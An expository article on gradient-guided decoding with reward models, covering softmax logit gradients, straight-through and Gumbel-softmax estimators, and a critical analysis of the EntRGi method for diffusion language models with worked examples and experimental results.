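# Following a Reward Model's Gradient Through a Language Model's Logits: When It Works and When It Drifts

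## Logits, reward models and the gradient between them

Gradient-guided decoding is a family of methods for improving a language model's answer while the model is still producing it. A second network, the reward model, scores the answer, and the gradient of that score gives the direction of change that would raise it. These methods adjust the numbers from which the answer is generated and leave the weights of both networks fixed. The usual alternative is to retrain the language model by reinforcement learning, but as Khanov, Burapacheep and Li point out in *ARGS* (2024), developers have to repeat that training each time the reward model changes.

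### From tokens to a score

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network stores a vector for each token, called its embedding, and works with these vectors from the first layer on. A token can also be written as a one-hot vector, which is a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The one-hot form is useful for taking derivatives because its entries are numbers that can be changed slightly, unlike the token's identity.

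After reading the prompt and whatever part of the response exists so far, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits affect them. Dividing all the logits by the temperature τ sharpens the distribution when τ is below 1 and flattens it when τ is above 1. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out the distribution is. With natural logarithms, three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80. The maximum for three tokens is 1.10, when all are equally likely. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats,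 so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base model is the frozen language model that supplies these probabilities.

A reward model r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number for quality. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, describe the usual construction. Developers start from the base model and put a linear layer with one output on top of its last layer. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the network to minimise

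−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.69; if the preferred one scores two points higher, it falls to 0.13. Since the loss contains only a difference, one could add any amount that depends on the prompt alone and the training would never notice. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and rewards for different prompts do not compare. The scores are also a rough stand-in for human preference. The reward model that Khanov and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice on 74.58% of the pairs in their validation set.

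Given a prompt and two frozen networks, the problem is to find a response with a higher reward than the one the base model would have written. Trying every possible response is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divides the practical methods into zeroth-order ones, which use only reward values, and first-order ones, which also use the derivative of the reward. The derivative is available because most reward models are neural networks of the same kind as the base model.

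### The gradient for a single token

Suppose that every token of the response is settled except one, and that finishing the response with token i earns reward rᵢ. The expected reward is J = Σ pₖrₖ. Raising logit i increases pᵢ and, since the probabilities must still sum to one, takes a little from every other token. In symbols, the derivative of pₖ with respect to zᵢ is pₖ(1 − pᵢ) when k = i and −pₖpᵢ otherwise. Multiplying each of these by rₖ and adding them up gives pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σ pₖrₖ, that is,

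∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for reinforcement learning, where the softmax assigns probabilities to actions. A logit rises if its token's reward is above the current average, weighted by probability, and falls if it is below. The change is proportional to the token's probability. In an example with three tokens whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the average reward is J = 0.4.

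| Token | Probability | Reward | Reward − J | Gradient | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.28 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The gradients sum to zero. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives this property for softmax updates in general. The step only moves probability from some tokens to others, and here it raises the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.53. Token C's reward exceeds the average by nearly three times as much as token B's does, but its gradient is only a third larger because C starts out half as likely as B.

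If we add a fourth token with probability 0.0001 and reward 10, far more than any other token's, J hardly changes. The new token's gradient is 0.0001 × 9.6, or about 0.001, which is less than a hundredth of token C's. The search therefore at first makes the best token less likely relative to C, the second best. After the step in the table, the ratio of the new token's probability to C's has fallen by about 15%.

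None of this depends on knowing a reward for each token separately. For any differentiable score F of the probabilities, the chain rule gives pᵢ(gᵢ − Σ pₖgₖ), where gᵢ is the derivative of F with respect to pᵢ. The factor pᵢ comes from the softmax, and a neural reward model reached through a softmax inherits it. (A temperature τ changes the probabilities in the formula and divides the whole by τ.)

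A small gradient therefore does not mean that the search has finished. Mei and colleagues construct a case with rewards 5, 4 and 4 in which the best action has a tiny probability 2ε. With ε = 0.001, the expected reward is about 4, one point below what is attainable, but the length of the gradient is under 0.003. They also prove that with exact gradients, a suitable step size and a single best action, the search eventually reaches that action. The remaining shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/(c²t), where t is the number of steps and c is the lowest probability the best action ever has. For c = 0.0001, the factor 1/c² is a hundred million. This is an upper bound and real searches may do much better, but it guarantees little for methods that take only a few dozen steps.

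Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same algebra. The logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J) − pⱼ(rⱼ − J), so an outcome that is ahead gets larger updates and pulls further ahead. They argue that the starting values of these products determine which outcome wins. This seems right for outcomes with equal rewards, but it is too strong when one outcome is strictly better than the rest, because it contradicts the convergence result of Mei and colleagues. As a worse outcome approaches probability 1, the average reward J approaches that outcome's reward, so its advantage shrinks to zero while the better outcome's advantage stays positive. The starting probabilities then determine how long the worse outcome stays ahead, and a search with a fixed number of steps can end before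 the better one overtakes it.

### What the search should be aiming for

Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest, however odd that response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback guards against this by charging for distance from the base model. Write π₀(y | x) for the base model's probability of a response and q for the distribution one is looking for. The KL-regularised objective is to maximise

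E[r(x, y)] − (1/α) KL(q ‖ π₀)

Here the average E is over responses drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/π₀) over the same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. A large α makes departures cheap. The optimum has a closed form, which Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, take as the target of their search:

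q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(α r(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is the tilted distribution, which reweights the base model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward. The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing the objective in terms of this distribution shows why it is the optimum. The objective becomes (log Z)/α minus 1/α times the divergence between the candidate distribution and the tilted one, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two are equal.

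For tokens A, B and C with α = 1, tilting changes the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. When the fourth token is included, its weight is 0.0001 × e¹⁰, about 2.2, and it takes 53% of the probability. The gradient barely raises this token's logit, yet the token is the most likely one in the target distribution. Halving α reduces its share to about 1%. Whether 53% is desirable depends on whether the reward of 10 is accurate. If the reward model has mistakenly given a high score to a strange continuation, the tilted distribution puts more than half its probability on that mistake, and the gradient's slowness is helpful.

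Computing Z(x) for whole responses is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible sequence. But Z(x) does not depend on y, so it drops out of the gradient of log q(y | x) with respect to y. This leaves the gradient of log π₀(y | x) plus α times the gradient of the reward. The two frozen networks can supply both gradients once the response has a continuous form.

### Logit ascent and its neighbours

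Logit ascent applies this idea to a full draft. It computes the derivative of the reward with respect to the logits at every position of a response and adds a small multiple of that derivative to the logits. It repeats this process, then converts the result back into text. Several other methods use rewards at inference time without computing this derivative, and the terminology of two of them can be confusing.

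Best-of-N, the simplest and standard comparison, draws N complete responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a good response has probability s, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N. For N = 64, that is 47% when s = 0.01 and 0.6% when s = 0.0001. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a base model of one billion parameters. Going from 8 to 32 to 64 samples raised the average reward from −9.59 to −8.07 to −7.16. The share of harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 43.7% and was then 43.9%, so the last doubling raised the reward without making the answers safer. A derivative can point towards responses that no sample contained, but the softmax introduces the factor pᵢ, so it points there only weakly when the base model gives the tokens low probability. This is some reason to doubt Yuan and colleagues' description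 of gradient search as free of the limits that the base model places on sampling.

For each new token, ARGS takes the base model's k most probable candidates, appends each one separately to the text so far, and scores the result with the reward model. It adds w times that score to the base model's output for the token, then either picks the token with the highest total or samples among the candidates. On conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset, with ten candidates and w = 1.5, Khanov and colleagues obtained an average reward 19.56% above that of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Because the same reward model was used to steer the text and measure the improvement, ratings from a separate model are stronger evidence. GPT-4 rated the steered answer better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Larger values of w made the text less coherent, and beyond a certain point they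 also lowered the reward.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to partial scores, which are unreliable when a reward model has been trained only on complete responses. Their method, GenARM, instead trains a language model as the reward model and defines a response's reward as the sum of the log-probabilities this model assigns to its tokens. This gives every possible next token its own score. The decoder samples each token in proportion to its base-model probability times its reward-model probability raised to the power 1/β, where β corresponds to 1/α. In logarithms, this again adds token scores, and decoding requires no derivatives. It takes one forward pass through each network per token, whereas ARGS scores k candidates. Xu and colleagues prove that such a reward model can represent any ordinary reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The proof applies to whole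 responses, but the decoder normalises after every token without summing over possible continuations, so its output distribution approximates the tilted distribution and may not equal it.

The "gradients" in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* by Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) are English prose. The method samples several responses, and the reward model ranks them. In response to three successive prompts, the language model then explains why the best response beats the worst (the "textual loss"), turns this critique into suggestions for improvement (the "textual gradient"), and uses the suggestions to write new responses. After two rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without preference training did better than Meta's preference-trained version on nearly all the benchmarks they tried. As in logit ascent, the weights stay frozen, but the method doesn't use the reward model's gradient and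 depends instead on the language model's ability to act on written advice.

The first methods to steer frozen models with gradients used smaller scoring functions. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), used word lists and one-layer classifiers to shift the hidden states of GPT-2. Qin, Welleck and colleagues, in *COLD Decoding* (2022), changed the logits themselves to satisfy constraints such as required keywords. Yuan and colleagues later applied general reward models to logits with their method SEA (2025), and Wang and colleagues combined such models with token-by-token decoding (2026). Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), applied reward gradients to diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together. Lin and Zhang, who use the gradient to choose a few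 tokens to insert, wrote in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) that relatively few methods had yet made reward-model gradients work for alignment.

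## How to differentiate through discrete tokens

The chain rule turns derivatives of the reward with respect to the token probabilities into changes to the logits. A neural reward model does not provide those derivatives directly, because it takes tokens as input, and the probabilities are no longer part of the calculation once the base model has chosen a token.

### Why sampling blocks the gradient

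Backpropagation starts at the reward and works back through every operation that led to it, including the choice of each token, multiplying their derivatives. Suppose that token A has a logit of 2.0, token B has a logit of 1.5, and the decoder picks the token with the higher logit. Raising B's logit to 1.9 doesn't change the text, so the reward stays the same and the derivative is zero. When B's logit passes 2.0, the text changes and the reward jumps, so the derivative is undefined at that point. Random sampling has the same problem because, for any given set of random numbers, the chosen token stays the same until a logit crosses some threshold.

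The average reward over all samples does change smoothly, but computing it exactly means scoring every possible response. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, instead estimates its gradient from samples. It draws a token and multiplies the token's reward by the derivative of its log-probability. Take the tokens A, B and C from the previous section, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The 70% of draws that produce A give an estimate of zero for all three logits. Drawing C gives (−1.4, −0.4, 1.8), while the true gradient is (−0.28, 0.12, 0.16), so B's logit moves the wrong way. These errors cancel over many draws. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) points out that the estimator is unbiased and never differentiates the reward function, but its variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the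 sample. For a one-hot token, that number is the size of the vocabulary.

The alternatives accept some bias in return for less noise, and they use the reward model's own derivative.

### Soft tokens, straight-through gradients and the Gumbel-softmax

Everything a reward model computes after the embedding lookup is differentiable, so one can skip the lookup and supply a vector directly. Write vₖ for the reward model's embedding of token k. A soft token is the average of these embeddings, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

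e_soft = Σ pₖvₖ

In the forward pass the reward model computes r(e_soft). In the backward pass, the derivative with respect to pₖ is the dot product of vₖ with ∇r(e_soft), the gradient of the reward with respect to its input vector. Passing this through the softmax gives

∂r/∂zₖ = pₖ ∇r(e_soft)·(vₖ − e_soft)

A token's logit rises if moving the soft token slightly toward that token's embedding increases the reward. The gradient still includes the factor pₖ, so the logits of improbable tokens still change slowly. The gradient is exact for r(e_soft), but the finished response will contain real tokens, and the reward model was trained only on real embeddings.

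The straight-through estimator gives the reward model a real token and computes the gradient as if the input had been soft. If e_hard is the embedding of the chosen token, the input is

e = e_soft + sg(e_hard − e_soft)

The stop-gradient operator sg leaves its argument unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Going forward, the two soft terms cancel and the reward model receives e_hard. Going backward, the gradient reaches the logits through the remaining e_soft:

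∂r/∂zₖ ≈ pₖ ∇r(e_hard)·(vₖ − e_soft)

The straight-through method is an approximation because it takes the slope at one point and applies it to a displacement that starts from another. Bengio, Léonard and Courville used the name in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), where they presented the method as a heuristic that copies the gradient across a random step. *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models* (2022) applied it to text, sending the gradient of a second network's score back through greedily decoded words into a language model's weights. Wang and colleagues use it in ∇-Reasoner with the weights frozen.

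The Gumbel-softmax makes the soft input depend on the random draw. One draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each token, computes the noise gₖ = −log(−log u), and adds it to log pₖ. Taking the token with the highest total is an exact way of sampling from p. Jang and colleagues replace that last step with a softmax at temperature τ:

yₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

In the plain form, the reward model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, e_y = Σ yₖvₖ. In the straight-through form, it receives the embedding of the token with the largest yₖ, but the gradient still passes through e_y.

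| Method | Input to the reward model | Gradient for logit k |
|---|---|---|
| Soft token | e_soft | pₖ ∇r(e_soft)·(vₖ − e_soft) |
| Straight-through | e_hard | pₖ ∇r(e_hard)·(vₖ − e_soft) |
| Gumbel-softmax | e_y | (yₖ/τ) ∇r(e_y)·(vₖ − e_y) |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | e_hard | (yₖ/τ) ∇r(e_hard)·(vₖ − e_y) |

*TokenChain* (2025), which sends a loss back to a speech recogniser, uses both straight-through forms. Both use a one-hot token in the forward pass, but one sends the gradient through p and the other through y. Using y has the advantage that it puts more weight on the sampled token. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (2022) recommends a surrogate like y, closely tied to the sampled token, because the surrogate replaces that token in the gradient.

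The temperature τ controls how closely y follows the draw. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, so token B is drawn. Its share yB is 0.56 at τ = 1 and 0.998 at τ = 0.1. The derivative of yB with respect to B's logit is yB(1 − yB)/τ, which is 0.25 at the higher temperature and 0.02 at the lower one. If B were instead tied for first with another token at τ = 0.1, the derivative would be 2.5. At low temperatures, most draws therefore give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports that the straight-through form has low bias but high variance when τ is small. For the plain form, *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) notes that the gradient is unbiased for the softened objective and biased for the original one. A practical advantage of straight-through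 methods is that the reward function needs to be defined and differentiable only at real tokens.

Jang and colleagues compared the estimators by training small networks to complete images of handwritten digits. With categorical variables, the test loss was 73.1 for the score function, 61.8 for straight-through, 59.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 for the plain Gumbel-softmax. The softest input gave the lowest loss, but this result may not carry over to reward models, because the digit networks could adapt to soft samples during training, while a frozen reward model was never trained on them.

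### Two errors, worked in two dimensions

Tejaswi and colleagues name the error in each case. The vocabulary error is the distance from the reward model's input to the nearest real embedding, and it is zero for straight-through inputs. The approximation error is the distance from the reward model's input to the soft point through which the gradient passes, and it is zero for soft tokens.

Let the embeddings of tokens A, B and C be (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). A confident base model gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and an uncertain one gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

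| | Confident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Soft token | (0.2, 0.15) | (1.2, 0.9) |
| Vocabulary error of the soft token | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Approximation error if the sample is A | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Approximation error if the sample is B | 3.80 | 2.94 |
| Approximation error if the sample is C | 2.86 | 2.42 |
| Average approximation error | 0.56 | 2.21 |

Both errors are larger when the model spreads probability over several tokens. Even when it puts most of the probability on one token, it occasionally samples an unlikely one, and then the approximation error is large. Instead of sampling, we can choose the real token whose embedding is nearest to the soft token. Here that is A, and it gives the smallest approximation error possible for a real token.

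*Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues, 2025) does this for images. Its method, APS, mainly restores blurred or low-resolution photographs. APS averages the embeddings of image tokens, rounds the average to the nearest valid code and applies the straight-through estimator. Tejaswi and colleagues compare their own method with a text version of APS, which they describe as using sampled tokens.

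Rout and colleagues also tried APS on the language model Dream-7B. Its score from an outside judge model rose from 3.75 to 4.58, a large gain, but the test had only 20 questions and no error bars. The judge and the reward model were both Qwen3 models, so they may share some preferences.

### Guiding a diffusion language model with EntRGi

Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B are diffusion language models. They start from a row of mask symbols and predict a probability distribution for every masked position at once. At each step, the decoder permanently fills in a few positions, usually those with the lowest entropy. These models suit reward guidance because a rough version of the whole response exists from the first step, and a reward model can score it.

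EntRGi (entropy-aware reward guidance), by Tejaswi and colleagues, mixes soft and real tokens according to how uncertain the model is. One denoising step goes as follows.

1. The diffusion model computes a distribution p for each masked position.
2. For each of these positions, the method computes e_soft, samples a token to get e_hard, and sets a weight w = H(p)/log K, where H is the entropy and K the vocabulary size.
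3. The reward model receives e_soft + sg(w(e_hard − e_soft)) at masked positions and real embeddings at filled ones.
4. The reward gradient updates the logits at the masked positions. The method repeats the calculation from the soft token onwards M times, with new samples each time.
5. The decoder samples tokens from the updated distributions at the positions it has selected and moves to the next step.

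The forward value in step 3 is e = (1 − w)e_soft + w e_hard. With w = 0 this is the soft token, and with w = 1 it is the straight-through input of APS. The stop-gradient also applies to w, so the gradient for logit k is pₖ ∇r(e)·(vₖ − e_soft), with ∇r evaluated at the mixed point e.

In the two-dimensional example, the confident distribution has w = 0.36. If the sample is A, the input is (0.13, 0.10), with a vocabulary error of 0.16 and an approximation error of 0.09. The undecided distribution is nearly uniform over the three tokens, so it has w = 0.99. If the sample is B, the vocabulary error is only 0.03, but the approximation error is 2.92, about the same as for APS.

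### Testing the argument for EntRGi

Tejaswi and colleagues argue that EntRGi is a strict improvement on APS at every entropy level. Its approximation error is w times that of APS, so it is smaller whenever w is below 1. Its vocabulary error is at most (1 − w) times the distance between e_hard and e_soft. They argue that this bound is small both when the model is confident, because the soft token is then close to a real one, and when the model is uncertain, because w is then close to 1.

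The algebra is correct, but the mixed point lies on the straight line between e_soft and e_hard, so moving it closer to one end moves it farther from the other. EntRGi has a lower approximation error than APS and usually a higher vocabulary error. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each error harms the gradient, which the distances alone do not measure.

The bound can also be large when the model is confident, because the model sometimes samples an unlikely token. When the confident model in the example samples B, EntRGi's input is (1.56, 0.10), which is 1.57 from the nearest real embedding, while the plain soft token is 0.25 away.

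w comes close to 1 only if the probability is spread over nearly the whole vocabulary. Tejaswi and colleagues put log K at about 11, so a probability split equally between two words has an entropy of 0.69 and gives w = 0.06, while an equal split among ten words gives w = 0.21. In the two-word case, if the embeddings are 4 apart, the soft token is 2 from each, and EntRGi moves it only to about 1.87 from the sampled one. For most ordinary uncertainty, then, EntRGi is close to plain soft tokens. It differs substantially from them early in denoising, when many positions have entropies of 4 to 6 and w is roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

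The argument also needs to connect distance to reward error. Tejaswi and colleagues assume that the reward at the mixed point is close to the reward at the nearest real embedding when the vocabulary error is small, and that the difference grows steadily with the vocabulary error. The first assumption is reasonable for small enough distances because the reward model is a continuous function. The second is much less certain. A neural network's output can change slowly in one direction and quickly in another, so two inputs at the same distance from a real token may have very different reward errors.

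They support the assumption by noting that soft tokens, which stray furthest from real embeddings, give useful but lower performance. That matches their results at a sampling temperature of 0.1. At 0.7, however, soft tokens earned more reward than APS on all three benchmarks, even though APS has no vocabulary error. This removes much of the evidence for the assumption but does not refute it, because APS has the other error.

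Even if the assumption holds, the gradient can point the wrong way, because the assumption is about the reward's value and the search uses its slope. Training on human preferences fits the values at real tokens but doesn't directly constrain the slopes there. Suppose the reward along the line from token A to token B is x(x − 3)/2, where x is the distance from A. The reward is 0 at A and 2 at B, where x = 4, but the slope at A is −1.5. If a model is almost certain of A and samples it, there is hardly any vocabulary error or approximation error, yet following the gradient lowers the logit of B, the better token.

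Approximation error has a similar weakness as a measure. If the reward were linear in the embedding, its slope would be the same everywhere, and straight-through gradients would be exact at any distance. Tejaswi and colleagues found lower approximation error for EntRGi than for APS in the early steps of decoding. But EntRGi's error is w times that of APS by construction, so the lower error does not show that EntRGi's gradients are more accurate.

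Both errors are also defined for each token separately. Early in denoising, APS samples a real token for every masked position independently, and the result may be a string of real words that no one would write. Rout and colleagues attribute incoherence in Dream's own output to this kind of independent sampling. A reward model trained on sensible answers was trained on few such strings, even though every embedding in them appeared in its training data.

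Experiments with other weights give EntRGi some support. Reversing the weight, so that uncertain positions get softer inputs, did consistently worse. Tejaswi and colleagues also tried setting w to the distance between e_hard and e_soft, divided by the largest such distance in the sequence. This follows the argument about errors more directly than entropy does, and it beat APS but fell short of EntRGi. For the best of four responses, the distance-based weight earned less reward than plain soft tokens on two of three benchmarks (3.72 against 3.95, 1.98 against 2.30, and 5.52 against 5.45). Entropy seems to be a good way to set the weight, but probably not for the reason given.

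### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Dream-7B and a Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Reward-Bench-2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which cover skills such as factual accuracy, safety and following precise instructions. Each method generated four responses of up to 128 tokens per prompt, and the guided methods took three gradient steps per denoising step. The reward model both guides and scores the text, so Tejaswi and colleagues added an outside judge, LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that rates responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the reward of the best of the four responses and the judge's score at temperature 0.7, with standard errors over five runs.

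| Method | Reward-Bench-2, reward | Judge | JudgeBench, reward | Judge | RM-Bench, reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.99 ± 0.23 | 4.15 ± 0.02 | 1.65 ± 0.18 | 3.91 ± 0.02 | 5.11 ± 0.20 | 4.02 ± 0.03 |
| Soft tokens | 3.95 ± 0.28 | 4.22 ± 0.02 | 2.30 ± 0.08 | 3.97 ± 0.01 | 5.45 ± 0.16 | 4.02 ± 0.03 |
| APS | 3.62 ± 0.27 | 4.22 ± 0.02 | 1.87 ± 0.14 | 3.93 ± 0.02 | 5.11 ± 0.14 | 4.00 ± 0.02 |
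| EntRGi | 3.91 ± 0.30 | 4.25 ± 0.02 | 2.44 ± 0.06 | 3.98 ± 0.02 | 5.70 ± 0.12 | 4.04 ± 0.01 |

EntRGi had clearly higher reward than APS on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. The judge preferred it on all three benchmarks, both at this temperature and at 0.1, by 0.03 to 0.05. Each difference is within about two standard errors, but all six have the same sign, so a small real advantage is likely. Tejaswi and colleagues also report about 33% more reward than APS, but this percentage has little meaning because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

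There is hardly any advantage over plain soft tokens at temperature 0.7. The judge's scores differ by 0.01 to 0.03, about the size of the error bars, and soft tokens had a slightly higher average reward over the four responses on two of the three benchmarks.

At temperature 0.1 the gap was much wider. EntRGi's best response had a reward of 3.07 on Reward-Bench-2, against 2.19 for soft tokens. The rewards were 1.73 against 0.68 on JudgeBench and 4.90 against 3.33 on RM-Bench, and the judge preferred EntRGi's response by 0.10 to 0.17. But the two methods' average rewards were almost equal (both were 1.62 on Reward-Bench-2). EntRGi's four responses varied more, so the best of them scored higher. The variation probably comes from the randomly sampled tokens in its inputs. At temperature 0.7 ordinary sampling already makes the responses varied, which would explain why soft tokens catch up.

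The best response from each gradient method beats best-of-N in almost every comparison, though APS only ties on RM-Bench at temperature 0.7. The average response does not consistently improve. On RM-Bench at temperature 0.1, unguided samples averaged 3.02, while soft tokens averaged 2.59, APS 2.46 and EntRGi 2.75. Tejaswi and colleagues' conclusion that all the gradient methods consistently outperform best-of-N therefore applies only to the best response.

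Every method in the comparison also generates four responses, but the methods take different amounts of time. With 128 denoising steps and three gradient steps in each, one guided response takes 384 backward passes through the reward model. In a speed test on 32 prompts with the same reward model, best-of-4 produced 0.31 samples per second and EntRGi produced 0.14. Increasing the number of unguided samples from two to four raised the best reward from 2.09 to 2.49. Doubling it again might bring the reward near EntRGi's 2.80 in about the same time as EntRGi, but the test stopped at four. With one gradient step per denoising step, EntRGi ran almost as fast as best-of-4 and scored 2.64.

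Cutting the number of denoising steps to save time isn't worthwhile, because guidance doesn't make up for the lost steps. At 64 steps, EntRGi still beat best-of-4 on Reward-Bench-2, by 2.34 to 1.30, but unguided sampling with the full 128 steps reached 2.99.

Using a larger reward model helped more than switching from APS to EntRGi. As the reward model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the judge's average score over the three benchmarks rose from 4.00 to 4.08 for APS and from 4.04 to 4.12 for EntRGi. With the smallest reward model, guidance did not help on RM-Bench, where EntRGi scored 3.98 and best-of-4 scored 4.01.

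Three or four gradient steps per denoising step worked best overall. Going from four to five lowered the judge's score on RM-Bench from 4.07 to 3.99 with the smallest reward model, from 4.14 to 4.05 with the middle one and from 4.16 to 4.06 with the largest. The drop appears with all three, so it is probably real, but on the other two benchmarks the average over reward models barely moved. The reward on RM-Bench had also mostly stopped rising by four steps. Tejaswi and colleagues write that the judge's score collapses beyond four steps and take this as a sign of over-optimisation, but "collapse" is too strong a word for changes this small.

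Guided responses can also serve as training data. Tejaswi and colleagues' RGRL procedure uses the diffusion model to generate four guided responses to each prompt, then updates the model's weights to make those responses more likely. With Dream-7B, the final reward was up to 0.90 higher than with diffu-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses only the reward model's scores, after the same number of training steps. In wall-clock time, RGRL was faster in only one of four settings. The evaluation used only the reward model that had guided the responses, so it is unclear whether the answers improved as much as the reward.

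### When the two models have different vocabularies

A soft token weights the reward model's embedding of each token by the base model's probability for that token. If a token is missing from the reward model's vocabulary, there is no embedding to weight. Best-of-N avoids this problem by decoding the response to text and retokenizing it for the reward model, but that conversion is not differentiable. Dream-7B is derived from a Qwen2.5 model and shares its vocabulary with the Qwen-based reward models. LLaDA-8B has its own tokenizer and shares only 45% of its vocabulary with Qwen3 and 55% with Llama 3.2.

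EntRGi sets the missing embeddings to zero. Tejaswi and colleagues say that only matched tokens then contribute to the gradient. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probabilities, but not the logits, because the softmax makes every probability depend on every logit. For an unmatched token k, setting vₖ = 0 in the gradient formula leaves −pₖ ∇r(e)·e_soft, which is usually not zero, so the token's logit still changes. Probability on unmatched tokens also moves the soft token towards the origin, away from the embeddings of the plausible words.

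Tokenization can still cause a problem even when both vocabularies contain every token involved. The language model may produce a word as two tokens where the reward model's tokenizer would use one. The reward model has an embedding for each token, but that split of the word was rare or absent in its training data.

Guidance still raised the reward for LLaDA-8B at temperature 0.7. With a one-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model, EntRGi's best response scored 6.40 ± 0.33 on Reward-Bench-2, compared with 5.34 ± 0.38 for best-of-4, 5.95 ± 0.31 for soft tokens and 6.32 ± 0.48 for APS. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-based reward model, the scores were 2.80 for EntRGi, 1.77 for best-of-4, 2.72 for soft tokens and 2.35 for APS. EntRGi's best response also scored highest on the other benchmarks, but with the Llama-based reward model, soft tokens had a slightly higher average on two of the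 three. These scores were computed on the finished text, so the gains hold for real tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues give no LMUnit scores for LLaDA-8B, so the only evidence of improvement comes from the same reward model that guided the generation. They expect the mismatch to become less common as developers start building reward models from diffusion language models.

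## Which reward landscapes give a usable gradient

When the base model and the reward model share a vocabulary, the straight-through estimator gives a gradient at any real response. But a derivative describes very small changes, and text can only change by whole tokens. The gradient is useful if it correctly predicts the reward after one token replaces another.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

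Let R(x) be the reward as a function of the response's one-hot vectors, with entries between 0 and 1 allowed. At one position, let gₖ be the derivative of R with respect to the entry for token k. Replacing the current token i with token j lowers entry i from 1 to 0 and raises entry j from 0 to 1. The first-order prediction of the change in reward is

Δⱼ = gⱼ − gᵢ = ∇r(vᵢ)·(vⱼ − vᵢ)

where the second form uses the reward model's embeddings and all other tokens stay the same. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, use the first form to sample from discrete distributions. A response of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about ten million possible single swaps. Scoring them all would take ten million runs of the reward model, but one backward pass gives a prediction for each.

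Logit ascent depends on these predictions even though it never explicitly swaps a token. The straight-through gradient for logit j equals pⱼ(Δⱼ − Σ pₖΔₖ), which is the formula pᵢ(rᵢ − J) with predicted gains in place of true rewards. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives this form and notes that it can be interpreted as a reward difference only if the reward is locally linear.

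The error of the prediction depends on how quickly the gradient changes. A gradient is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most Ld. Suppose that the response moves in a straight line by a displacement δ. After a fraction s of the way, the gradient has changed by at most Ls‖δ‖, so the accumulated error is at most

∫₀¹ Ls‖δ‖² ds = L‖δ‖²/2

A swap changes one entry by −1 and another by +1, so ‖δ‖² = 2 and the error is at most L. For k swaps at different positions, ‖δ‖² = 2k and the error is at most kL.

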